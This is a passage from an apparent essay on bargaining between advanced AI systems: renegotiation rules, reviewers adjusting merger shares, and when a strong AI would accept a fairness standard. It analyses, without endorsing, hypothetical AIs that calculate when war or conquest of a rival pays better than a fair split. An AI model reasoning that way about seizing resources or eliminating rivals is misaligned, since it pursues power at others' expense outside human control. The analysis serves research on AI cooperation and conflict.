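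Another method is for each party to add a renegotiation rule. The parties bargain as before, but if their demands conflict, each proposes something better for both than fighting, and they adopt it if their proposals match. The Center reports a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues in which such a rule leaves no party worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the merger, conceding would give the strong AI 0.78 and the weak AI 0.10, which matches the result of the first commenter's method and is better than war for both.

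Whether the refusal policy has any effect depends on what replaces the war. Both AIs would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war to fighting, but a 90-10 lottery gives them expected payoffs of 0.90 and 0.10, the same as the power-weighted merger. The strong AI would therefore lose nothing if the weak one refused, and the policy would have no effect. The Center recognises the general problem that parties may demand more once conflict has become less harmful. It expects a party to join such a scheme only if joining does not encourage its rival to demand more. Nobody has settled exactly what this condition requires, and the results about when AIs would agree to these schemes depend on assumptions that the Center wants to examine further.

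Safe Pareto improvements are therefore a useful addition to an unconscionability standard, since they can prevent a disagreement over whether to split 78-22 or 90-10 from destroying 0.30 of the total. But they are a poor substitute for the standard because they preserve each side's bargaining power, including power that comes from threats.

### Changing the shares

If a merger fails review, the reviewer could void it, raise the weak party's share to the floor, or impose a fair division. Voiding is right when the parties would return to peace and the weak one wants to be free of the deal. If war would be unavoidable without the merger, voiding it hurts both parties, so changing the shares is usually better.

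Raising the weak AI's share only to the floor gives the strong AI no reason to ask for less than 0.90. American courts sometimes refuse to trim an abusive clause for the same reason. Imposing a fair division is better, but it deters an excessive demand only if the reviewer always catches it. Suppose 78-22 is fair and she catches unfair mergers 80% of the time. A strong AI that demands 0.90 then expects 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.804, more than it would get by asking for 0.78. To remove that advantage, she would have to leave the strong AI with no more than 0.75 when she caught it.

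Such penalties have a limit, because the strong AI would rather fight than accept a share below 0.63. If the reviewer catches only half of all unfair mergers, she must reduce the strong AI's share to 0.66. If she catches fewer than about 44%, she would have to reduce it below 0.63. A poorly informed reviewer can therefore correct individual mergers but cannot make unfair demands unprofitable.

Judges are often reluctant to write new terms for the parties, as Justice Brown was in *Heller*. Reviewing the merger in advance answers part of this objection, because both AIs still exist when the reviewer announces the new shares, and either can reject them. The reviewer is only telling them which merger she will support.

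Changing the shares may work even after the merger, when rescission is impossible. The weak AI no longer exists, but the successor still pursues its objective of making thumbtacks. An AI that cared only about thumbtacks would not mind having disappeared, and a successor that later discovered an unfair forecast could compensate it fully by making more thumbtacks, provided enough resources remained. This remedy would not help a party that wanted to survive for its own sake, and it requires a successor whose designers told it to look for unfairness in its own origins.

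### Why a strong party might accept

A strong AI would give up 0.12 by accepting 78-22 instead of 90-10, but whether this leaves it worse off depends on what would happen otherwise. If the weak AI has committed to the refusal policy, demanding 0.90 gives the strong AI an average of 0.78 and a 44% chance of war, while accepting the standard gives it 0.78 for certain.

It might also expect to be the weaker party one day, but that alone gives it little reason to accept. An AI with linear utility and an even chance of being on either side expects 0.50 from both a 90-10 rule and a 78-22 rule. It would prefer the second only if it had diminishing returns or if the rule saved it resources elsewhere, most likely on weapons. If the fallback is peace, a military advantage gives neither side leverage in the negotiations, so both can spend those resources on paperclips and thumbtacks instead.

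These reasons disappear if the strong AI can win with little destruction. With a 90% chance of victory, it expects more from war than the 0.80 the peace floor allows it if war would destroy less than about 11% of the total. It would reject a floor of a quarter of the gain from peace if war would destroy less than about 14%, and an equal division of that gain if the figure were below about 17%. Floors measured from war avoid this problem because they always leave the strong party better off than fighting, but they do so by giving the weak party less as its position gets worse. An AI that could conquer its rival with almost no damage, and was sure it would never meet a stronger one, would have no selfish reason to accept a standard that protected the rival's peace.
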